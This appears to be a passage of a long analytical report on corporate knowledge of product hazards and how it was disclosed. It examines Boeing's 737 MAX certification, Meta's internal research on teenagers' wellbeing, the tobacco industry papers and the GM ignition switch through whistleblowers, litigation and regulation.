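Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, dealt with the FAA office that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Leverkuhn and Teal approved the stronger version of MCAS, he asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. His reason was that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

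By November 2016 Forkner knew, or at least suspected, that MCAS could activate at low speed. After it did so in a simulator, he told a colleague in an instant message that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The colleague replied that nobody had told the two of them about the change. In January 2017 Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another training document.

Boeing gave the messages to the Justice Department early in 2019, but the FAA did not receive them until October, when they also became public. The messages make the March 2016 request look more like ignorance than deceit. The January 2017 request is harder to excuse, although Forkner's lawyer said the messages were about a simulator that was not working properly.

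### The alert that did not work

The AOA Disagree alert was meant to warn pilots when readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, a sign that one of the sensors was faulty. Boeing had made the alert standard on the MAX. But because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with a separate angle-of-attack display, an optional extra that fewer than 20% of customers' aircraft had.

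Boeing tested the software in July 2015 and missed the error. It found the error in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, and decided to wait until 2020 to fix it. Systems engineers, pilots and an authorised representative reviewed the matter. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. The company that wrote the software believed the airlines knew. A year after the discovery, Boeing supplied Lion Air with a manual that described a working alert. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

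The FAA learned of the fault only after that crash, more than 14 months after Boeing had found it, and the public learned in spring 2019. Boeing said that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe and that its senior leaders had not known about it. The FAA's acting head agreed that safety rules did not require the alert, but said that once it was part of the approved design, it had to work on every aircraft. The committee thinks a working alert could have led Lion Air's crew and mechanics to the bad sensor on the flight before the crash.

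### Withheld, or scattered?

The alert and the 10-second result are clear cases of withheld information. In both cases, people at Boeing knew a specific fact, could have stated it in a sentence, and did not tell the FAA before the first crash.

Boeing says that it told the FAA many times about the wider operating range of MCAS, and that FAA staff watched the new version during test flights. But Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe how MCAS worked at low speed. The FAA office that dealt with pilot training was also separate from the one that certified the design, so it could agree to leave MCAS out of the manual even though other FAA staff had seen the stronger version in flight.

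The international panel wrote that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information was fragmented and went to disconnected groups. It believed that FAA engineers with all the details would probably have demanded a special study, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. The press sometimes lost this distinction between withheld and fragmented information. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reported that, according to the panel, Boeing had withheld key information and the FAA had lacked the expertise to understand the system. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) put more weight on the agency's "limited involvement" in oversight.

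After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. According to the inspector general, a draft of the review concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood the full system from Boeing's safety assessment, but it identified no breach of the rules. Requiring companies to hand over information would not alone have solved this part of the problem, because someone at the FAA also had to read all of it together.

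The House committee's report has limits as evidence. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". Phrases such as "culture of concealment" are the staff's interpretation, but the facts about the test, the naming plan and the alert come largely from Boeing's records. The committee published many of these records, but outsiders cannot as easily check those it kept in its files, including the engineer's original 2012 email.

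### The FAA's own estimate after the first crash

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA also held information that the public lacked. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet would have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed three months after the estimate.

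An airliner fleet flies for decades, so the estimate implied an average of less than one crash a year, and officials may have thought they had time. But the estimate depended on what the FAA then knew about how pilots would respond, and Boeing had still not given the agency the 10-second result. That month, Boeing did tell the FAA that it had not repeated its failure analyses after the 2016 redesign.

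The estimate became public at a House hearing in December 2019. In an interview that month, Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. Pilots and passengers could have used the estimate a year earlier, when only government employees could disclose it.

### Did any insider see the whole danger?

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory near Seattle where Boeing built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme in June 2018, four months before the first crash, to warn that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality. He said he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". The two men met in July. Pierson later testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, the executive answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

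Pierson's email proves that he gave the warning, and the committee found other evidence of schedule pressure. But his warning was about how Boeing built the aircraft, not how it had designed MCAS. The faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 did not come from Pierson's production line. It was a used part that a Florida repair company had rebuilt and a mechanic had installed the day before. Pierson was right to be alarmed, but acting on his email would not necessarily have revealed the software flaw.

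Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who had worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, filed an internal complaint in 2019, after both crashes. He said managers had rejected a safety feature called synthetic airspeed, a computed speed that an aircraft can compare with its sensor readings. The feature could have helped expose bad sensor data. Company emails from 2013 support his central claim, and the committee found that managers rejected the feature because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

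Some engineers raised concerns related to the fatal flaw while there was still time to correct it. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, the representative raised concerns about its repeated activation. When asked about bad sensor data, a colleague wrongly said that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting that month, engineers and pilots decided that no redesign was necessary. They recorded their reasons in an email but not in the formal certification documents, and the representative did not take the concerns to the FAA.

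The evidence shows different people holding different parts of the picture:

| Fact | Who knew before the crashes | Who did not know, or may not have |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS relied on one sensor | The representative who asked about it in 2015 | Teal, the chief project engineer |
| It could activate repeatedly | Engineers and test pilots, by June 2016 | Teal |
| A slow response could be catastrophic | The 2012 test team; at least four representatives | Teal, Leverkuhn, the FAA |
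| The 2016 redesign made it stronger | Teal, Leverkuhn, some FAA staff | The FAA official who approved its removal from the manual; possibly Forkner at first |
| The pilots' manual left it out | Forkner, the FAA's training office | Leverkuhn, when Forkner made the request |
| The sensor alert did not work | Engineers, pilots and a representative, from 2017 | Airlines, the FAA, Boeing's senior leaders by its own account |

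Nobody in the committee's account clearly knew all six facts. Teal had approved the design, but no engineers reported to him directly. The most complete record may have been the March 2016 version of Boeing's internal requirements for MCAS, which contained both the new limit of 2.5 degrees and the "catastrophic" result of a slow pilot response. Anyone who read it could have asked whether a stronger system made a slow response more dangerous. Boeing updated the document three more times and left that result almost unchanged. A whistleblower who gave the FAA this document could have told it more than most of the people involved could have from memory.

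Later Boeing whistleblowers mostly raised manufacturing problems. The best known is Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer who told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that workers had forced together sections of another aircraft, the 787. Boeing disputed that this made the aircraft unsafe.

### The criminal case

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training office about MCAS. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company kept to the terms.

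Prosecutors then charged Forkner with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him. The acquittal does not mean that the FAA's training office had the information it needed. If knowledge of a danger is spread across a company, it can be hard to convict any one person of hiding it.

In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms that December. In 2025 the department decided not to prosecute. In November, Wicho (2025) reported in *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* that the judge had dropped the case at the government's request, despite disagreeing with the decision. The company will therefore probably not face a criminal trial that would test the evidence about who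 knew what.

Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*, reports that Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died on flight 302, heard Boeing admit in open court that it was 100% responsible for the crash. That admission does not by itself reveal more about what the company's employees knew.

### The 2020 reform

Congress responded by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. The FAA must also examine assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. These duties would probably have covered the single sensor and the four-second assumption, but it is less certain that they would have covered one slow response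 in a simulator. The Act also gives the FAA a say in who serves as authorised representatives, forbids managers to interfere with their work, and extends legal protection to whistleblowers at aircraft manufacturers.

Evidence of the Act's effect is mixed. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, because Boeing's workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. This was a production failure of the general kind Pierson had feared, and better disclosure of design information would not have prevented it. The following month, a group of experts convened under the Act reported on Boeing's safety culture. They found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its authorised representatives, leaving fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish representatives through their pay and layoff rankings.

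## Research a company did on its own users: Facebook and Instagram

Merck had to report its trial results to the FDA, and Boeing had to show the FAA that its aircraft met the rules. Facebook, which owns Instagram and renamed itself Meta in October 2021, did not have to show any regulator that Instagram was safe for teenagers. Its researchers studied the question anyway, but no law required the company to publish their findings.

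Outsiders could repeat only part of this work. Anyone can ask teenagers how Instagram makes them feel, as two American teenagers did for a science competition. Nearly 90% of the 98 students who answered said social media harmed their mental health. But only the company could sample from all its users and compare their answers with records of what they had seen. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose studies found little correlation between social media use and depression, said people talked about Instagram like a drug, but "we can't study the active ingredient". The quotation comes from *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), the Wall Street Journal article that first revealed the company's research.

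### What Frances Haugen disclosed

Frances Haugen was a product manager at Facebook who worked on political misinformation, not on teenagers. Before she left in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network, where researchers posted findings for their colleagues. She gave them to Congress, the Wall Street Journal, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The Journal later published six of the Instagram studies. *Research on Instagram and teens*, by the campaign group Fairplay, summarises them.

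Others had asked Facebook for this information. In August 2021 two senators requested the company's research on young people's mental health. Facebook replied with a six-page letter but did not include the studies, saying it kept them confidential to encourage frank discussion among its staff. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist who had warned Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, about teenagers' mental health, visited its headquarters in January 2020 for a briefing on Instagram. Facebook's researchers had presented two studies on the subject to colleagues a few months earlier. Haidt told Wells and colleagues that nobody suggested to him that the company had research showing a problem.

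### "One in three teen girls"

The most quoted slide came from a 2019 survey of 22,410 Instagram users in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Respondents reported whether they had experienced each of six randomly chosen problems, such as loneliness or poor body image, in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. They were then asked whether Instagram had made one of the problems they reported better or worse, or had no impact on it.

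Two consecutive slides summed up the answers. The first was titled "Instagram is more likely to make things better than worse", and the next read "But, we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

The figure covered only teenage girls who had reported a body image problem and then received the follow-up question about it. According to Facebook's notes in *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, there were fewer than 150 of them across the six countries. Pratiti Raychoudhury, the company's head of research, reported in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that 22% of these girls said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it had no impact. That leaves 32.5%, or fewer than 50 girls, who said it made things worse. Even for a random sample of 150, the margin of error would be seven or eight percentage points either way, and the company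 said that this sample was not random.

Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made the denominator explicit. The newspaper did say that the slide summarised research "about teen girls who experience the issues", but a reader could easily miss that qualification. The slide's title did not include it, and the claim spread without it. In 2025 lawyers suing Meta quoted the slide in a court brief and gave the sample as 22,410 users.

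### Suicidal thoughts, pressure and hidden "likes"

The second study, *Teen Mental Health Deep Dive*, combined an online survey of about 2,500 British and American users with focus groups of 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles. One slide showed that 6% of American and 13% of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram. But the chart left out everyone who said none of their problems had started there, which by Facebook's estimate roughly doubled the percentages. The company preferred to say that about 1% of everyone surveyed, or 16 people, had suicidal thoughts they felt began on Instagram. That percentage isn't comparable with those on the slide, because its base includes the many teenagers who had no suicidal thoughts.

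According to another slide, teenagers "blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" without being prompted. This finding came from the 40 focus group participants, whom the company had recruited because they already had negative experiences. The interviewers' guide also included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so it is hard to know how spontaneous the answers were. The same presentation reported that teenagers found Instagram's overall effect positive.

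A later survey, which the company analysed in early 2021, avoided the problem of small numbers by including 50,590 people in ten countries. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, and 34% felt a lot of pressure, or extreme pressure, to look perfect there. But a larger sample does not show whether Instagram caused these feelings.

The company could come closer to answering that with an experiment, by changing the app for some users and not others. In Project Daisy, it hid the number of "likes" on posts, because teenagers had said the counts made them anxious. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that they "didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures". The company still offered the change to all users in May 2021, after executives had argued that the press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Adam Mosseri,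 the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that the feature made little difference to how people felt.

### What the slides could prove

On 29 September 2021 Facebook published the first two studies with a critical note on almost every slide. It wrote that the research recorded users' perceptions, did not represent all teenagers and could not show cause and effect. It also called the wording of some slides "myopic" and said some conclusions might be "researcher speculation".

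Some outside specialists agreed with much of this. Paul Marsden, a psychologist, wrote in *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021) that the studies were opinion polls, not the "smoking gun" the press had described. In *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health* (2022), Fitton, Read and Thompson found that some charts combined two survey questions without explaining how. They still thought the slides were useful for identifying problems worth studying.

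The researchers were angry. One complained that the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". A researcher on the survey of teenagers later testified that the notes made it sound "like I was just guessing", and that the team had made the sample as representative as it could. Another employee wrote privately that the company had good reason to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit.

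That last criticism holds even though the slides are weak evidence of how much harm Instagram does, because they are good evidence of what researchers told their managers. Top executives reviewed the research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited it. When Congress asked him about children's mental health in March 2021, he mentioned research on the benefits of using social apps to connect with other people. Haugen's opinion of Instagram matters little here, because she supplied documents that others could read for themselves.

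### Arturo Béjar and the choice of metric

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user safety work from 2009 to 2015. He returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021, after his daughter received unwanted sexual advances there. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, he emailed Zuckerberg and other executives with results from a survey of about 238,000 users. Among those aged 13 to 15, 24.4% said they had received unwanted advances in the previous seven days. The research team later lowered that figure to 13%.

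Bejar (2023) says in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that Zuckerberg never replied. The information took two years to become public, partly because government investigators subpoenaed Béjar in 2023 to testify about his emails. When he reread them, he concluded that nothing had changed, and he then spoke to the press and the Senate.

Béjar accused Meta of publishing data that grossly understated the harm. Meta's main public measure was prevalence, the estimated share of content views that went to material breaking its rules. Prevalence does not count unwanted advances as such, so self-harm content allows a closer comparison. Meta reported that such content made up at most 0.05% of views. A 2021 survey of nearly 250,000 users, apparently the one Béjar used, found that 6.7% had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, on the platform within a week.

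One figure is 134 times the other, yet both could be true. If one view in 2,000 breaks the rules and such posts are spread evenly, a person who sees 140 posts in a week has this chance of meeting at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 6.8%

Real posts are not spread evenly, and users may count content that the rules allow. But the calculation shows how a tiny share of views can affect a large share of people. A parent would probably want to know what a child sees in an average week, which Meta's figure for the average view did not show.

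The two measures also counted different things as harm. Fortune (2023) reported that sending a child a vulgar sexual message does not necessarily break Instagram's rules. A count of violations could therefore miss it. During Béjar's first period at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate company policy. In half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider.

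Official reports missed most of what the survey found. Béjar told executives that 51% of users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1% of those users reported it, and that the company removed something in response to 2% of the reports. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience and 51 would report it, leading to about one removal.

Prevalence is still useful because it tracks how well a company enforces its own rules and does not depend on what each user means by "unwanted". Survey results can change substantially when researchers re-examine them, as the cut from 24.4% to 13% shows. But if a company publishes only prevalence, the public cannot see the harm that its rules permit. Béjar wanted regulators to require a regular survey and quarterly publication of the results.

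### The experiment that Meta stopped

The most important later disclosure came from discovery in American school districts' lawsuits against Meta and other platforms. *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), filed in November, quotes hundreds of internal documents. Several concern Project Mercury, an experiment Meta designed with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019.

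Staff planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with others who kept using both. Random assignment addresses the main weakness of the leaked surveys, because the two groups should differ only in whether they stop. Staff wrote that their design was "much higher quality" than outside research. In a pilot, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

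Meta then halted the project, saying that bad press about the company had biased the participants. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether that could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like "tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad".

According to Legal Reader, Meta spokesman Andy Stone answered that the pilot had tested whether the study's design could overcome expectation effects, and that the design had failed to do so. This objection is reasonable because people know whether they have stopped using Facebook, and those who think it is bad for them may report feeling better regardless of its actual effect. A larger study could have investigated this by comparing participants who expected to benefit with those who did not, but the project was stopped before the question was resolved.

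Outsiders could have reached a similar general finding by paying volunteers to stay off Facebook, as academic economists had already done. But for about five years, only insiders knew about the pilot's result, the decision to stop and Clegg's doubts.

The school districts' brief also accuses Meta of lying to the Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked if Facebook could determine whether heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered "No". By then it had the Mercury pilot and a 2019 slide reporting that young people attributed their anxiety and depression to Instagram. Neither measured the correlation the senators asked about, so the answer may have been literally defensible, but it did not tell them that relevant research existed. The brief argues one side's case using quotations chosen by that side's lawyers, and Meta never had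 to answer it before a jury in the first of these cases.

### Virtual reality, verdicts and settlements

In September 2025 a group of current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about research on children using the company's virtual-reality headsets. Two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate subcommittee that company lawyers had restricted such research after Haugen's leak. Sattizahn said that a teenage boy interviewed in Germany described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother in virtual reality, and that a manager then ordered the researchers to erase the recording. Meta called the allegations a false story built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 virtual-reality studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since 2022.

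Lawyers might never have learned of the German interview through discovery, because they cannot obtain a recording that no longer exists and companies can usually withhold legal advice. Only someone who was there could describe the interview, which also makes the account harder to check.

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in lawsuits over social media and children. In May, Meta joined Google, TikTok and Snap in settling the first federal school-district case, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group. In August, it agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion, a week into a trial at which Zuckerberg was due to testify. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traces the states' case to an investigation that followed newspaper reports, beginning with the Journal's in 2021. Haugen's disclosure thus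 helped start the litigation, which gave lawyers the power to demand documents she had not copied.

The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta had deceived anyone. One of its terms limits features that encourage social comparison, such as "like" counts. The company had tested hiding those counts in Project Daisy and found no measurable effect on well-being. The public can know this because Haugen copied the results.

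The main disclosures came out as follows:

| Information | Known inside | Public | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two 2019 studies of Instagram | Autumn 2019 | September 2021 | Whistleblower (Haugen) |
| Project Daisy's results | 2020 | September 2021 | Whistleblower (Haugen) |
| Survey of unwanted advances | 2021 | November 2023 | Whistleblower (Béjar), after a subpoena |
| Lawyers' limits on virtual-reality research | After the 2021 leak | September 2025 | Whistleblowers |
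| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Discovery |

### The incentive not to look

Haugen was able to copy slides about teenagers only because Facebook had studied them. Competitors that did less research attracted less attention in 2021. A company in this position can reasonably conclude that studying harm is dangerous for the company itself. This incentive is also relevant to AI firms' unpublished research.

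There is evidence that Meta's staff drew this conclusion. In 2023 researchers began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year, but only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute over the study. One person objected to giving the study a memorable acronym because that would make it sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". ABC 17 News' *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports that Béjar described a culture of "see no evil, hear no evil" to senators.

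But Meta continued its research, surveying more than 1,000 mental health clinicians in 2022 and 60,000 people in 12 countries in 2023 about losing control of their use. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes another Meta study. Researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how they felt about their bodies and examined what Instagram had shown them, which outsiders could not do. For the 223 who often felt bad, posts related to eating disorders or judgements about bodies made up 10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3% for the others, according to the Oman Observer. The study does not establish whether the posts caused the bad feelings or whether unhappy teenagers sought them out.

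Meta published none of these studies when it completed them. The evidence therefore fits a company that kept doing research but became more careful about who approved it, what staff wrote down and who might read it. The evidence that fear of leaks reduced the total amount of research is weaker, because outsiders cannot count the studies Meta decided not to begin. Haugen's disclosure did not cause the halt to Project Mercury, which came earlier.

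Requiring every platform to run the same survey on harm and publish the results would change this incentive, because the company that looked hardest would no longer be the only one with embarrassing numbers. Mosseri told the Journal that he was "very proud" of Instagram's research, and a common duty would make such research less risky for a company's reputation.

### Letting outside researchers in

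The European Union has tried giving independent researchers access to the data instead. Since 2023, Article 40 of its Digital Services Act has required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let qualified researchers study public data, such as posts and how many people viewed them. For non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence, funding and plans for protecting the data, and can then order the platform to provide it. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, including risks to minors and to mental health.

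The part covering public data has worked poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made applying for data so burdensome that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. Meta denied breaking the law. In December the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Access to non-public data started later, because the detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. This access is more relevant here because comparing teenagers' feelings with the posts they saw required non-public data. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens security or trade secrets, but they must suggest another way to meet it. The Commission's rules list the results of tests on new features among the data that researchers may request, which might cover an experiment like Project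 Daisy. The rules would not give researchers Béjar's email or the messages about stopping Project Mercury.

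## Records of what a company knew: tobacco and the General Motors ignition switch

The messages about stopping Project Mercury are evidence of what Meta's managers knew, not of whether Facebook harms people. As with the Rock 'n Play, whether a product is dangerous and what its maker knew are separate questions, and evidence of the maker's knowledge usually has to come from the company's own people or records.

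### Why a company's knowledge matters

American juries can add punitive damages to compensation if a company knew its product was dangerous and disregarded the danger. General Motors (GM) faced this problem long before its ignition switches failed. Anyone who looked under a Chevrolet Malibu could see that the fuel tank was behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind might rupture it. But *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) describes an internal 1973 memo in which a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, calculated what fuel fires cost the company. He assumed 500 deaths a year at $200,000 each, or $100 million in total, which came to $2.40 per car.

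The memo did not prove that the tank was defective, and Ivey wrote in it that nobody can really put a value on human life. GM told the first courts that the calculation was one engineer's own thinking. It lost that defence in 1998, when a Florida case revealed a note by a GM lawyer who had found the memo in 1981. The lawyer described the memo as potentially among the most harmful documents the company could ever have to produce. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Malibu. The courts later cut the total to about $1.2 billion.

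A US carmaker must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car-safety regulator, about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. To enforce that rule, NHTSA needs to find out when the company knew about the defect. Customers also have an interest in what a company knew, because if it denied a danger its own staff had recorded, they have reason to doubt its next assurance.

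### What the tobacco papers added

Scientists had publicly established the main danger of cigarettes by January 1964. That month, a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee was more cautious about nicotine and classed smoking as a habit rather than an addiction.

Six months earlier Addison Yeaman, the chief lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, had written in a memo that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling it. The public did not see the memo for three decades. In April 1994 the company's chief executive told Congress under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive.

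The memo came out weeks later because Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied the company's papers. His work for the company's lawyers made him an insider. Cummings and Pollay recount that a box of the copies reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, on 12 May 1994. The sender used the name "Mr Butts", a cartoon cigarette. Glantz (1996) recalls in *Stubbing out the truth* that the box held 4,000 pages.

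Glantz and his colleagues analysed the papers in a series of articles in the medical journal JAMA in July 1995. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) lists two sources besides the box: Congress and the private papers of a former officer of British American Tobacco (BAT), Brown & Williamson's parent company. Brown & Williamson claimed that someone had stolen the pages from its files, PBS reports, and this claim helped to show that they were genuine.

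The papers revealed more about nicotine than about any other subject. *Nicotine and addiction* (1995) found that employees of the two companies had studied and discussed its effects as a drug from 1962 to 1984. Outside scientists could study nicotine too, but they could not know that the company's chief lawyer had accepted a conclusion that the company was still disputing in public.

The papers are less straightforward on cancer. *Conspiracy Theory Tobacco Litigation* (1997) cites news reports that some executives considered cigarettes a risk for cancer and heart disease as early as 1963. Yeaman's memo lists both, but as conclusions he assumed the Surgeon General's committee would reach. Project Janus is better evidence. In these experiments, which BAT commissioned from the mid-1960s, a German laboratory produced tumours in mice by painting smoke residue on their skin. Independent scientists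 had published the same kind of result in 1953, so the tumours were not a new finding. But no experiment on mice could have revealed that in 1985 a Brown & Williamson lawyer proposed removing the Janus reports from the research files as "deadwood" and considered shipping them to BAT.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered the role of lawyers, either. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) used the papers to examine how the industry's lawyers helped choose which scientific projects it paid for.

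The Lancet's *AMA Rewrites Tobacco History* (1995) called the findings in the JAMA articles "hardly new", because the national media had reported most of them a year earlier. This is fair about the timing, but the articles gave readers a systematic analysis instead of a few striking quotations.

### What Wigand could prove

People often remember Williams together with Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's head of research from 1989 to 1993. The two men supplied different kinds of evidence. Wigand gave an interview to CBS, which held it back in November 1995 because it feared the company would sue. In the parts CBS broadcast the following January, he alleged that Brown & Williamson viewed cigarettes as "a delivery device for nicotine". He had also testified in a Mississippi lawsuit that senior officers, including the chief executive, spoke of being in the nicotine delivery business.

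Wigand's testimony was valuable because it concerned recent years, whereas the company research in *Nicotine and addiction* ended in 1984. It was evidence that executives still held the old view of nicotine in private while denying it in public. But the testimony relied on Wigand's memory of conversations, while anyone could read what Yeaman had written in 1963 without having to trust Williams, whom the company was suing for taking the papers.

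### From 4,000 pages to an archive

Brown & Williamson sued the University of California for the return of its papers and lost, and in July 1995 the university put them online. The leak gave lawyers suing the industry the names of people and projects to ask about. Minnesota, which had sued in August 1994, obtained tens of millions of pages from several companies through discovery. Its settlement in May 1998 required the companies to keep the documents open to the public. A settlement with 46 other states that November required the companies to post documents online, and the university later built a searchable library from them.

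Researchers can use the archive, unlike a leak, to check a document against the surrounding record. Williams chose what to copy, so a reader of his box could not tell whether a damning memo was typical. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, shows how this checking can be done. Broad searches for phrases such as "nicotine addiction" returned more than 40,000 results. The researchers then used the names and project titles in unclear documents to find related ones, and they left out content they could not verify.

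### How the ignition switch disabled the airbags

The tobacco papers show that people in the industry understood a danger and disputed it in public, whereas most of the people at GM who dealt with the faulty ignition switch understood only part of the danger.

The switch used a spring-loaded plunger to hold the key in the "Run" position. GM's specification called for a twisting force of at least 15 newton-centimetres to turn the key from there to "Accessory", about the force of a 1.5-kilogram weight hanging one centimetre from the centre. The plunger was too weak to provide it, so a heavy key ring, a pothole or the driver's knee could turn the key. The engine then stalled, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The car also cut power to the module that senses a crash and fires the airbags, so they would not deploy if the driver lost control and crashed.

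In a statement of facts attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015), GM admitted that the supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 repeatedly found the switch too weak. Raymond DeGiorgio, the GM engineer in charge, wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM sold the switch in several small cars, including the Saturn Ion and the Chevrolet Cobalt. It has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from working. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives a later count of 124.

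The stalling was public knowledge. Journalists experienced it while test-driving the Cobalt, and in June 2005 GM confirmed that a driver could cut the engine by bumping the key, but said this was not a safety issue. The company had already warned its dealers that February, telling them to advise customers to take unnecessary items off their key chains. The *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the internal investigation that GM's board commissioned, notes that the warning went to dealers and not to consumers.

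Outsiders could not see how GM chose the wording of its next notice. The February warning had used the word "stall", which customers would naturally use to describe the problem. When GM replaced that warning with a formal bulletin later that year, a senior manager left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not find the bulletin. About 430 customers received the key insert it recommended.

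Outsiders connected the switch to the airbags before GM's investigators did. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, the police officer who examined the car reported that the switch appeared to have been in "Accessory", preventing the airbags from deploying. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same explanation in April 2007 and cited GM's own bulletin. GM still had not acted on the connection five years later.

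### Two different parts with one number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a switch with a longer plunger for new cars, which made the key harder to turn. According to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014), the supplier had designed that switch five years earlier, and the change cost nothing. DeGiorgio broke GM's rules by keeping the old part number, so nobody could tell the new switch from the defective one without taking it apart. Cars already on the road kept the defective switch.

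This confused GM's investigators for years. They saw that the airbag failures stopped with later Cobalts, but according to their records every Cobalt had the same switch. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that DeGiorgio denied making a change when asked in 2009. He denied it again in 2012, and later claimed not to remember authorising it. Other engineers had known about the change. A March 2007 note, in a file about a different problem with the Ion, recorded that he had increased the force.

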